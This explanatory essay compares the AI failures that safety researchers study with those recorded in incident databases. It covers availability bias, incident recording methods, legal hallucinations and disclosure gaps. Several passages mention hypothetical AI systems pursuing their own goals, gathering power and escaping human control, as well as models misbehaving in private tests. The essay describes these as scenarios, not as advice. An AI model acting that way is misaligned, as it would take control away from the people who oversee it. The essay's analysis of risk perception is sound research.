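# Which AI failures get studied and which ones happen

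## Why memorable risks draw attention

AI safety studies how artificial intelligence systems cause harm, or might come to cause it, and how people can prevent that. Some of the failures it deals with are easy to picture. For example, a machine much cleverer than any human might pursue a badly chosen goal and gather power, because power helps with almost any goal, until humanity loses control of its future. Novels and films told versions of this story long before anyone could try to build such a machine. Other failures barely make a story. Every day, chatbots state false things in fluent prose, and users believe them without anyone noticing the error.

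Early writing on AI safety focused on powerful machines. When people later began recording actual harms, they logged many more ordinary problems, such as fraud, false accusations and invented facts. Whether that gap was a mistake is partly a question of psychology, since whatever makes a danger memorable can also make it seem likely.

A *failure mode* is a way in which an AI system, or its use, goes wrong. An *incident* is a recorded event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Public incident databases collect these events, mostly from news reports. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Incidence* is how often a failure happens per unit of use or time, which differs from the number of recorded cases. A thousand recorded errors in ten thousand uses is a rate of one in ten, while the same number in ten billion uses is one in ten million. *Salience*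 is how easily a risk comes to mind, regardless of how often it happens.

### Judging frequency by what comes to mind

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples of it come to mind. They called this rule of thumb the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common things are easier to remember than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

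In one of their ten studies, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. But it is much easier to think of words by their first letter, and 105 of the 152 chose the first position for most of the letters. Offering money for accuracy made no difference. In another study, people heard a recording of 39 names, either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men or 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 listeners asked which sex had more names on the list, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

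Tversky and Kahneman could check judgments about letters and names by counting, but an event that has never happened has no occurrences to count. For such events they offered a conjecture, which they illustrated but did not test. They suggested that people judge how likely the event is by trying to construct a story that leads to it from the present. If they find a compelling story, the event seems probable, and if they find none, it seems close to impossible. Tversky and Kahneman also suggested that someone who has pictured one course of events finds it hard to picture a different one. As an example, they said that an accidental nuclear war feels more likely after a film about one. Before advanced AI existed, beliefs about it had to come largely from this sort of exercise.

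In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) tested the idea on real dangers. They made 106 pairs from a list of 41 causes of death in the United States, and asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, which cause in each pair killed more people and how many times more. People mostly chose correctly when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, though some of the errors were very large.

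| More common cause | Less common cause | True ratio | Students who chose correctly | League members who chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | All accidents | 1.85 | 20% | 23% |
| Suicide | Homicide | 1.3 | 32% | 30% |
| Asthma | Tornado | 20.9 | 42% | 68% |
| Lightning | Botulism | 52 | 37% | 45% |

On average, the students estimated that accidents were 25 times as deadly as stroke. Most of the causes of death that people overrated were sensational, and most of those they underrated were undramatic, though people also underrated lightning, which is a dramatic cause of death.

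Lichtenstein and colleagues also reviewed 184 days of the local newspaper in Eugene, Oregon. Homicide killed 23% fewer people than suicide, but the newspaper reported it 9.6 times as often and gave it 15 times the space. It reported no deaths from 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. To see whether a warning would reduce the bias, the researchers explained it to a new group of students, showed them earlier wrong answers and asked them to do better. On average, 53.8% of the warned students improved on the old answer, compared with 52.4% of unwarned students.

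Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic followed this up in 1979 with a study of two newspapers on opposite coasts, reading alternate months over a year. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the results. Diseases killed almost a hundred times as many people as homicide, but homicide got about three times as many articles as diseases did. People's estimates of the deaths from each cause correlated at about 0.70 with the deaths the papers reported. With the true death rate held constant, the correlation was 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other. Slovic and colleagues warned that this does not prove newspapers mislead their readers, because editors may also print what readers already think important.

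The link between headlines and misjudged risks, which textbooks treated as established for decades, now looks much weaker. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, searched for replications that had measured both press coverage and people's estimates, found one from Germany and one from Switzerland, and reanalysed them alongside the 1978 American data. The media over-represented dramatic deaths in all three datasets, but people overestimated them only in the American one. The pooled data were about seven times as likely if drama made no difference to people's estimates as if it did. The number of cases people knew of in their own social circles predicted their estimates far better than media coverage did.

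News coverage is still skewed. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* compares the causes of American deaths in 2023 with coverage in major outlets. Heart disease accounted for 29% of deaths. Homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage, although terrorism killed 16 people that year.

The lesson for AI is therefore narrower than the textbook version. Incident databases draw on press coverage, so skewed coverage affects them whether or not it changes anyone's beliefs. Pachur's result suggests that to understand AI researchers' beliefs, we should look at the people they know as well as what they read. A researcher probably knows several colleagues who worry about superintelligence, and may well know nobody who has had to fight a false accusation produced by a computer.

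### Warnings from the field's founders

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the people who did most to make vivid AI scenarios famous, also warned that they can mislead. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he surveyed threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He told readers to distrust their sense of which futures are realistic, because much of what they had seen of the future came from fiction. He called this the good-story bias, in which scenarios that suit fiction feel familiar and therefore likely. He pointed out that few films show humanity going extinct suddenly and without warning, although that may be much more probable than an invasion of robot warriors that human heroes repel.

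Bostrom recommended shifting some belief from exciting scenarios to boring ones. This doesn't necessarily mean worrying less, since he thought the combined probability of existential risks might even go up as a result. He also called the evidence on how people misjudge risk ambiguous, and the later replications support that description. In a scenario from the same paper, someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom's advice implies that readers should consider this scenario slightly less likely because it is so exciting.

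In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, went through the psychology at greater length. Much of what he took from it concerns the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. That cannot be right, since every case of A and B is also a case of A:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination and social justice. Of 88 students, 89% thought it more probable that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. They may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. A bet with real money avoided that ambiguity. A die had four green faces and two red ones, and players won $25 if the sequence they chose turned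 up somewhere in 20 rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with a green in front, so it could turn up only if the shorter one did too. Still, 65% of 125 students picked the longer sequence, which looks more like what a mostly green die would produce.

One group of professional forecasters rated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group rated the chance of both a break and a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave a higher figure. Adding a detail makes a story more convincing even though it makes the event less probable.

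A detailed account of how AI brings about disaster is a conjunction of this kind. If it needs seven independent steps, each 90% likely, its probability is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. The broad claim that AI will cause a disaster by one route or another is a disjunction. If there are seven independent routes, each with a 10% chance, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. People tend to overestimate the probability of the chain of steps and underestimate that of the set of routes. A single takeover story therefore reveals little about how likely a takeover is, whether a critic picks it apart or a reader is moved by it. Yudkowsky applied the same point to reassuring arguments. A case for safety that depends on five conditions all holding is also a conjunction, and it also sounds more convincing as it gets more detailed.

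Vivid scenarios can also misdirect spending. Yudkowsky cited the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complained that the American government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot" terrorism at the expense of emergency services that could respond to any disaster. It is harder to get people excited about such general services.

### Small hazards taken as the upper limit

A person can also go wrong by trusting experience too much. The geographer Robert Kates studied people who lived and worked on flood plains, and concluded in 1962 that they were "very much prisoners of their experience". They thought it worth preparing only for losses as large as those from the floods they remembered, and could not bring themselves to imagine a bigger flood.

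Protection can make this worse. Dams and levees stop the small regular floods, so people conclude that the land is safe and build on it. Yudkowsky cites research from 1978 which found that floods became rarer, but each one did so much more damage that average yearly damage rose. He concluded that people generally treat small hazards as a limit on how bad things can get, rather than as a reason to expect that larger ones are possible. Human extinction is the extreme case because nobody has any memory of it.

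Availability also leads people to underestimate risks when examples of harm don't come easily to mind. Slovic and colleagues give the example of bad drivers, who speed and tailgate trip after trip without an accident and take each safe arrival as evidence of their skill. Sales of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake, then fall as the memory fades.

A record without disasters can be weak evidence of safety. Yudkowsky uses an example from the writer Nassim Taleb, an investment that earns $10 with a probability of 98% and loses $1,000 with a probability of 2%. On average it loses $10.20 each time. Yet the chance of thirty rounds without a loss is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so most people who hold it that long will have seen only profit. A thousand independent trials without a disaster make a disaster rate above roughly three in a thousand unlikely, but they are very little help in ruling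 out a rate of one in ten thousand, which would mean a great many disasters in a product with a billion users. This inference also depends on the next trial resembling the earlier ones. If an AI company's last ten models caused only minor trouble, that is weaker evidence about an eleventh that can do things they could not.

Bostrom gave a further reason for doubt about the worst outcomes, which is that any observer will find that humanity has survived so far, however dangerous its past was, because nobody would be left to observe its extinction. Societies learned to manage fires and car crashes by trial and error, but that also doesn't work when they can't recover from the first error.

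Lists of known failures can also lead people to underestimate the failures they leave out. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw a diagram of the reasons a car might not start and estimated the share of failures due to each. Some saw a version with three of the main branches missing. Their estimate for "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to about 47% to cover the missing causes, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, did almost as badly. A catalogue of past AI incidents can have the same effect if readers assume its categories are complete.

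### When attention counts as distorted

Roy-Stang and Davies (2025) extended Yudkowsky's list of biases to AI developers, safety researchers and policymakers. They argued that availability could lead these groups to make both errors, inflating a danger they keep hearing about or missing one with no precedent. Their paper reviews existing literature and contains no measurements of AI researchers, so how strongly these biases affect the field is still guesswork. They advise writing out a long list of possible harms before choosing which to work on. That seems more promising than telling people to be careful, given how little the 1978 warnings achieved.

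Hindsight also biases how people judge past decisions about risk. Yudkowsky describes an experiment, based on a real court case, about a city that had hired nobody to watch a drawbridge, which could become blocked and cause a flood. Of the people who learned only what the city had known beforehand, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to call for precautions. Of those who also learned that a flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent. In a further group told to guard against hindsight, 56% did. Anyone who now asks whether AI researchers focused on the wrong dangers is likewise judging past decisions with knowledge of what happened later.

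Bostrom's discussion of the first atomic bomb suggests a fairer standard. Some of the physicists who built it worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know that it could not have, but the physicists did not know this at the time, so for them the risk was real and deserved attention.

By this standard, attention is distorted when it departs from what the evidence at the time justified on four counts: how severe a failure would be, how likely it was, how much further work could do about it (its tractability), and how far ahead of the harm that work had to start (its lead time). Incident counts are mainly evidence of likelihood, and imperfect evidence even of that. A mismatch between what researchers study and what the records contain is therefore a reason to check the other three, but does not show distortion by itself. A failure with a thousand recorded cases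 and a known fix may need money and enforcement but hardly any research. One with no cases may deserve ten years of work if it would be catastrophic and a remedy would take that long to find. It may also deserve none, because anyone who argues from lead time still has to give reasons, not just a vivid story, for thinking that the danger is coming and that early work will help when it does.

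## How records of AI incidents are made and what they miss

No one directly counts AI failures. A failure enters the record only if someone notices it, someone writes about it in public and someone else adds it to a database, and most failures probably miss at least one of these steps. In one recorded case, a patient in Australia agreed to let an AI scribe, a program that listens to a conversation and writes it up, transcribe a first appointment with a urologist. The scribe added a false claim that the patient used psychedelic mushrooms. The broadcaster ABC ran the story on 14 August 2026. Five weeks later, the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page listed it as incident 1695.

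### From the appointment to the database

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018. He took the idea from aviation, where investigators keep records of accidents so that others can avoid repeating them. Contributors send in news stories, court documents and other public sources, and editors decide how to handle them.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the editors' rules. An editor first saves the source as a "report", then decides whether it describes a new incident. A second newspaper story about the same event, or a lawsuit that follows from it, becomes another report on the same incident, so heavy coverage of one event doesn't inflate the count. A new incident has to be a specific event in which an identifiable AI system helped to cause harm or a near miss. To judge whether the AI helped to cause it, editors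 ask whether the same harm would probably have happened without the AI. The scribe case clearly meets this test, because the doctor had no reason to write about mushrooms.

The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and names the developer, the organisation that used the system and the people it harmed. The title of incident 1695 includes "reportedly" because the database records public allegations and its editors do not judge whether each is true.

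The last step, classification, often lags behind. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reported that the database then held more than 750 incidents, of which researchers had classified 214 by type of harm and 188 by technical cause.

The scribe's error could easily have gone unrecorded. If the doctor had spotted the sentence and deleted it, the editors would probably have left the error out, because their rules normally exclude errors that stay in private drafts. If the patient had complained only to the clinic, there would have been no article to submit.

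Even events that make the news can take years to enter the database. In October 2022 a local television station reported that a police lieutenant in Kansas had used a licence-plate reader system to track his estranged wife. The database did not list the case until September 2026. Totals for recent years therefore keep growing, and a fall in the latest figures may only mean that nobody has entered the cases yet.

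### What the main collections count

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The best-known collections also gather their material in different ways.

| Collection | What it covers | How it gathers cases | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Specific events of alleged harm or near harm involving AI | People submit sources and editors review them | 1,597 incidents in July 2026 |
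| AIAAIC repository | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Its staff and contributors document public reports | 1,478 entries in a 2026 dataset |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Harms, and also hazards that could lead to harm | Mostly automated collection from world news | 7,027 entries in the same dataset |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Incidents from the AI Incident Database, sorted by risk and severity | It classifies existing entries | Depends on the AI Incident Database |

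The 2026 dataset comes from *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, which combined three of the collections to study how organisations respond to failures. It used 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database and about six times as many from the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Much of that difference comes from the methods used to collect incidents. According to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, the OECD monitor added about 330 incident reports a month in 2025. At that rate, it would collect more entries in five months than the AI Incident Database has in its whole existence.

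The AI Incident Database roughly doubled between 2024 and July 2026, and the OECD's monthly count of incidents and hazards has also risen. The MIT tracker can't serve as an independent check on this growth because it inherits whatever the AI Incident Database includes or misses.

### What goes into a count

The route from event to entry can be written as a simple formula:

recorded count = true events × chance of being noticed × chance of being reported × chance of being submitted

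Each chance applies only to events that got through the previous step, and the last one also accounts for whether the editors accept the case. The table below applies the formula to two kinds of failure, using numbers invented for illustration.

| | False figures in office documents | Robotaxis hitting pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| True events in a year | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| Chance that someone notices | 5% | 100% |
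| Chance that the press reports it | 0.01% | 50% |
| Chance that it is submitted and accepted | 20% | 80% |
| Recorded count | 1 | 80 |

The false figures are 5,000 times as common as the collisions, but the collisions have 80 times as many entries because a collision has a 40% chance of reaching the database and a false figure has a one-in-a-million chance. Counting entries would therefore give the wrong answer about which failure is more common, and a bigger database built in the same way would not fix this.

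Changes in incident counts over time are also hard to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that raw counts combine how readily people report harm, how much they use AI and how often that use causes harm. If use of a product triples while the harm per use halves, and reporting stays the same, the count rises by 50% even though the product has become safer. To see the improvement, researchers need to divide the count by the amount of use (the *denominator*), but for most kinds of AI harm that figure is not public.

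Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than absolute numbers, because a constant bias cancels out when comparing one year with the next. But reporting habits change. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, describes two opposing pressures on the AI Incident Database. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, while each failure becomes less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. According to the paper, the second effect is probably much stronger, in which case the growing totals understate the growth in harm.

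Entries also vary widely in how many harms they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, each concerning one person, and twelve for 2025. The twelve represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, because a few summarised reports about large numbers of users. Three others described safety tests. Recorded harm rose sixfold in a year if counted by entries and more than five-thousandfold if counted by harms, but neither figure measures how the danger to a given user changed.

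### Invented citations in court

The chances in the formula are unusually high for court filings. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. Legal citations follow a rigid pattern of two names, a volume, a law report, a page and a year, so a model trained on many of them can easily produce a new one that looks right. Nothing in this process checks whether the case exists. The model usually cites famous cases correctly because its training text mentions them often. That text may contain very little on a narrow point of law, and an invented case that fits the argument can then be a more likely continuation than a statement that there is none. An invented case is a *hallucination*, a false statement that a model presents as fact.

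Developers of legal research tools try to prevent this by having the model search a library of real documents before it answers. That helps, but the model still writes the answer and can misdescribe a real case. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools.

The problem became famous in 2023, when a Manhattan judge in *Mata v. Avianca* penalised two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most such filings since then have come from people representing themselves, often because they could not get a lawyer.

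Courts are good at catching invented citations. A citation refers to a specific public document, so anyone can look it up, and opposing lawyers have a strong reason to. *Beyond the Mirage*, an article from the New York State Bar Association, describes an appeal over a mortgage in which the plaintiff's lawyers found that six cases in the defense's opening brief did not exist. The defense called these citation or formatting errors and then cited more invented cases. In total, its papers contained 23 fake citations. Judges also check citations, and they often describe the fakes they find in public decisions.

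The safeguards sometimes fail. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out a trial court's order after finding invented cases in material from both the prosecutor and the judge. Two weeks earlier, a court in Québec had annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on sources that did not exist.

Both cases appear in a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. He includes cases where a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, plus a few where AI use was only alleged. He does not try to count every fake citation or use of AI in court. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, with about 90% of the decisions written that year. The total reached 1,398 in May 2026 and, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking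 hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), 2,334 by 23 November.

Although the total keeps rising, the number of new cases each quarter seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. A little over halfway through the fourth, he had logged only 117. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools.

That is probably part of the explanation, but the formula suggests two others. One is that he finds some cases late. The total grew by 1,622 between late December and late November, while the quarterly figures for 2026 add up to only 1,390. At least 200 of the additions therefore seem to be older cases, and the figures for recent quarters will probably also grow as he finds more.

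The other possibility is that the errors have become harder to notice. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes a federal appeals court's observation in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law. A quick search exposes a case that doesn't exist, but someone has to open the real case and read it to catch a false quotation.

Court cases also allow a rough estimate of the rate of recorded incidents. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from the legal software company Clio, compared the roughly 955 American cases then in Charlotin's database with about 40 million cases filed in the United States since the start of 2023, which comes to about one in 41,000. Vaquill (2026), another legal technology company, reported an American count of 1,492 by October, which would be about one in 27,000 on the same 40 million cases.

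Clio warns that the true rate is almost certainly higher, because some fake citations go unnoticed. Many of the 40 million cases in the denominator will also have involved no AI, so the figure cannot show how often a filing written with AI contains an invented case. Charlotin thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

### The same error where nobody checks

Suppose an office worker asks a chatbot for the size of a market, and it invents a number. The number goes into a presentation, and a manager uses it to set a budget. No opposing lawyer is looking for mistakes, and there may be no source to look up. A colleague who spots the error will probably just correct the slide. Even if the company loses money, it has little reason to tell a journalist.

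All the chances in the formula are therefore close to zero, and the editors' rules for the AI Incident Database lower them further. The rules exclude hallucinations in private drafts and usually wrong answers that nobody relied on. This is sensible for a record of harm, since otherwise every mistake by a typing assistant would qualify. But it also means the database can contain almost no records of what may be the most common failure of language models. Paeth and colleagues point out that when an application has millions of users, even a small chance of hallucination can affect thousands of people.

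The legal profession is unusual because its documents are public and it has people whose job is to challenge them, so Charlotin's database shouldn't be read as evidence that lawyers are unusually careless with AI. Nor can we assume that offices have the same error rate as courts, or that most office errors matter. Some will be harmless and others expensive, and incident records don't show how many there are of each.

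### Harms that do not fit the form

Some harms are difficult to record, even when people know about them, because they are not single events. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) admitted that their definition of an incident was "eventy". Two years after the AI Incident Database launched, its review queue had filled with problems that did not qualify as incidents because they were not yet tied to an actual event.

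Incident records are most likely to miss slow harms, because they depend on a reportable event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD monitor. It warns that the records over-represent sudden and alarming events. A child may gradually become dependent on a chatbot, or have their opinions slowly shifted by it, without any single event that someone would report. The records also contain no accounts from children themselves, because every case comes through an adult such as a journalist or lawyer.

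Harm can also be spread so thinly that no victim stands out. Paeth and colleagues discuss an incident in which YouTube reportedly recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to say that any one viewer suffered harm, though the effect on an election could be serious. The editors included the case, but they consider such entries among the hardest to analyse or compare. They had a different difficulty with a Dutch system that wrongly accused families of benefit fraud, because nobody could say exactly when the harm began or ended, or whether it was one incident or thousands.

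News reports are also a poor guide to causes. A journalist can describe what a chatbot said, but usually has no access to the model, its instructions or the company's logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that insulted minority groups. The AI Incident Database attributed the insults to "distributional bias". That label helps sort cases, but an engineer would need much more detail to prevent a repeat. Paeth and colleagues write that outsiders sometimes cannot recover the facts because the company has changed the system or lost the records. Two incidents recorded as the same harm may also have entirely different causes.

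### What companies keep private

Companies hold much of the missing information, including user complaints, internal error reports and often the number of people who use a product. McGregor (2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* why they rarely share it. A person who sues for damages has to show harm, and their lawyers could use an honest internal account of how a product hurt someone as evidence. McGregor thinks the incentive to stay quiet has grown stronger since March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction while some two thousand similar lawsuits awaited the outcome.

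Publicly traded companies in the United States must tell investors about important events and risks. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked whether these companies' filings mentioned known AI incidents. They started with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, and matched 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual reports, quarterly reports and notices of major events from the following twelve months.

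The companies identified the specific incident in only 4 of the 307 cases (1.3%). In three more, they mentioned a lawsuit or investigation that followed from it, so they disclosed 7 at most. For 278 incidents, the researchers found only general statements about risk, and fewer than a third of those statements covered both the technology and the kind of harm involved. They found nothing relevant for the remaining 22. To check their method, they read all the relevant documents for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found nothing they had missed.

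The few incidents that companies disclosed mostly involved large financial losses or legal trouble. The property company Zillow reported a charge of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported $478 million in costs from restructuring its self-driving car company, Cruise. The researchers could not trace any disclosure to the 57 incidents in which generative AI made an error.

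This doesn't show that companies broke the law, since they only have to disclose what a reasonable investor would think important, and one chatbot's mistake rarely matters to a company the size of Alphabet. The study does show that documents for investors cannot fill the gaps in news coverage, but it can't show how many incidents remain secret because it began with cases that were already public. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose, had a related problem. When a company's documents do not cover an incident, outsiders can't tell whether it cost the company nothing or the company left the cost out. That study also had to exclude firms that did not file with the American securities regulator, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

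### Duties to report

Laws could compel companies to report what they would rather keep private, but existing laws require little of this reporting. Mengesha and colleagues reviewed the laws that existed as of May 2026.

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act require companies to report serious incidents. Under Article 73, companies that supply or use AI systems the Act classes as high-risk must report to national authorities. Under Article 55, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report to the EU's AI Office. Nobody has to combine these reports or publish them. Mengesha and colleagues also object that the Act's definition of "serious" leaves out many harms that an ordinary person would call serious.

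California's law, SB 53, is narrower. It applies to a handful of companies that develop the most advanced models and covers only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. New York will have a similar law from 2027. Neither law requires the authorities to make the reports public. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required or even encouraged companies to report AI incidents.

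An invented citation or a false note in a patient's file is far below California's reporting threshold. The law targets the kind of disaster that AI safety researchers have worried about most, which makes sense for a government that wants early warning of one. But even if every company complies, the reports will contain almost nothing about everyday failures, so researchers will still have to rely mainly on the press for those.

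### A record with its own bias

Relying on the press brings back the skew towards dramatic deaths that Lichtenstein and colleagues found in an Oregon newspaper. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which describes a large collection of air accident records, cites more recent research by van der Meer and colleagues on news coverage of air accidents from 1996 to 2017. Fatal accidents became less frequent over that period, but each one received more attention. Someone who judged air safety by the amount of news about crashes could easily have missed the improvement.

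AI incident databases limit this problem by treating many articles about one event as one incident. But an event still has to be interesting enough for someone to write the first article. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that the databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent chronic or widely spread harms. *Whose Risks Count?* adds that they over-represent large, English-speaking companies. A mistake by ChatGPT is news almost anywhere, but the same mistake by a small company's product in Indonesia may never reach an editor who reads the language it was reported in.

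The incident record is therefore a biased guide to what AI safety researchers ought to study. Researchers may have paid too much attention to dramatic scenarios, but journalists also prefer dramatic stories. If most recorded failures are still fairly ordinary, then ordinary failures probably make up an even larger share, by number, of those that actually happen.

A low count is almost no evidence of rarity for failures that are easy to miss, such as a false figure in a spreadsheet. It is better evidence for dramatic failures, because reporters would have wanted to cover them, but only if they happened where outsiders could see them. A model that misbehaves during a company's private tests can stay out of every database until the company decides to publish what happened.

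## What researchers study compared with what is recorded

Since 2025, several groups have compared AI research with recorded AI incidents. To measure research, some counted the risks that experts list, others counted published papers, and one looked at which faults companies ask outsiders to report. Their results differ partly because they used different measures.

### Risks on lists and incidents in the news

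*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison. It sorts developers' concerns, researchers' concerns and actual harms into the same seven categories. The developers' concerns come from model cards, the pages on which people who share an AI model describe what it does and how it can go wrong. Rao and colleagues downloaded 461,181 cards in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models. The researchers' concerns come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. The actual harms are the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025.

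| Category | Developers' model cards | Researchers' risk lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | About 40% together with the next row | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | See above | 24% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
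| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The 40% is what remains after subtracting the other five rows. System failures include the scenario that early safety writers worried about most, an AI system pursuing its own goals. That scenario made up less than 1% of incidents and less than 1% of developers' risks.

Rao and colleagues concluded that both developers and researchers tend to overlook malicious use and misinformation. The gap in malicious use is large for developers but only five percentage points for researchers, and differences in labelling could account for much of the researchers' gap. People labelled the researchers' risks by hand, while a language model, GPT-4o, labelled the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the hand-labelled risks, its labels matched the human ones 83% of the time. It put 32 risks, about 3% of the list, under malicious use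 when people had put them elsewhere. It may also have missed some real cases of malicious use, so it could have overcounted or undercounted them. Many of the disagreements are judgment calls, since a faked video of a politician is both malicious use and misinformation.

A bigger problem is that the repository counts entries in lists of risks, not research effort. *The AI risk repository* (2024) drew on sources as different as an overview of catastrophic risks, a journal article on harm to animals and a report on a model for assessing credit risk. A framework that lists a risk once adds one entry, however many people study that risk, and a framework that splits unemployment into four risks adds four. The 18% for socioeconomic harm therefore reflects how often people who list AI risks mention it, and doesn't measure how many researchers work on it or how much funding they have.

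The percentages in the developers' column partly measure which paragraphs people paste into their cards. Of the 64,116 cards with a section on risks, 52,983 still had the blank template in that section. Many of the rest were copies of each other, and the comparison counted the copies. It used 37,401 mentions of risks, of which 2,863 were distinct.

Developers also seem to know of more possible failures than they write on the cards, so a card that doesn't mention fraud is weak evidence that its author never thought of it. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 and surveyed 86 people who build software on top of existing models, and compared their concerns with 874 incidents. The developers were generally well aware of possible failures, and misuse was one of their main concerns. But they often did too little about these risks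 when preparing a project and choosing a model, mainly because they lacked clear guidance.

Socioeconomic harm accounts for 18% of researchers' risks but only 4% of incidents, a gap too large to be explained by labelling. Rao and colleagues argue that the researchers are looking ahead, because such harms take longer to appear and are less likely to make the news. Incident databases do tend to miss slow harms, so much of the gap may come from incomplete records. But incomplete records can't show that the researchers were right either, because a harm the databases can't capture is absent from them, just as a harm that never happened would be.

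### Why the shares need not match

Putting percentages side by side suggests that they ought to be equal, but a share of incidents and a share of harm depend on different things:

share of incidents = (events × chance of being recorded) ÷ the total of this product for all failures

share of harm = (events × average harm) ÷ the total of this product for all failures

The table below uses invented numbers for three failures in one year.

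| | Events | Cost of each | Chance of being recorded | Share of incidents | Share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | 10,000 | $1,000 | 1% | 90% | 10% |
| Wrong answers at work | 1,000,000 | $5 | 0.001% | 9% | 5% |
| Power grid failure | 1 | $85 million | 100% | 1% | 85% |

Scams make up most of the record but cause a tenth of the total harm. Suppose the power grid fails once in ten years. In each of the other nine years, scams cause two thirds of the harm and grid failures cause none, so anyone who looked at only one of those years would think research on power grids was a waste.

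The share of papers on a type of failure depends on what researchers find interesting, what they have data on and what conferences will accept, rather than on either formula. Whether the shares match therefore doesn't by itself show if researchers chose well.

Better scores on safety tests also don't reliably show that AI is doing less harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 standard tests for AI safety, points out that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm the model does. The score counts toxic replies in a test, but the harm depends on who receives such replies and what happens next.

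### What leading companies and universities publish

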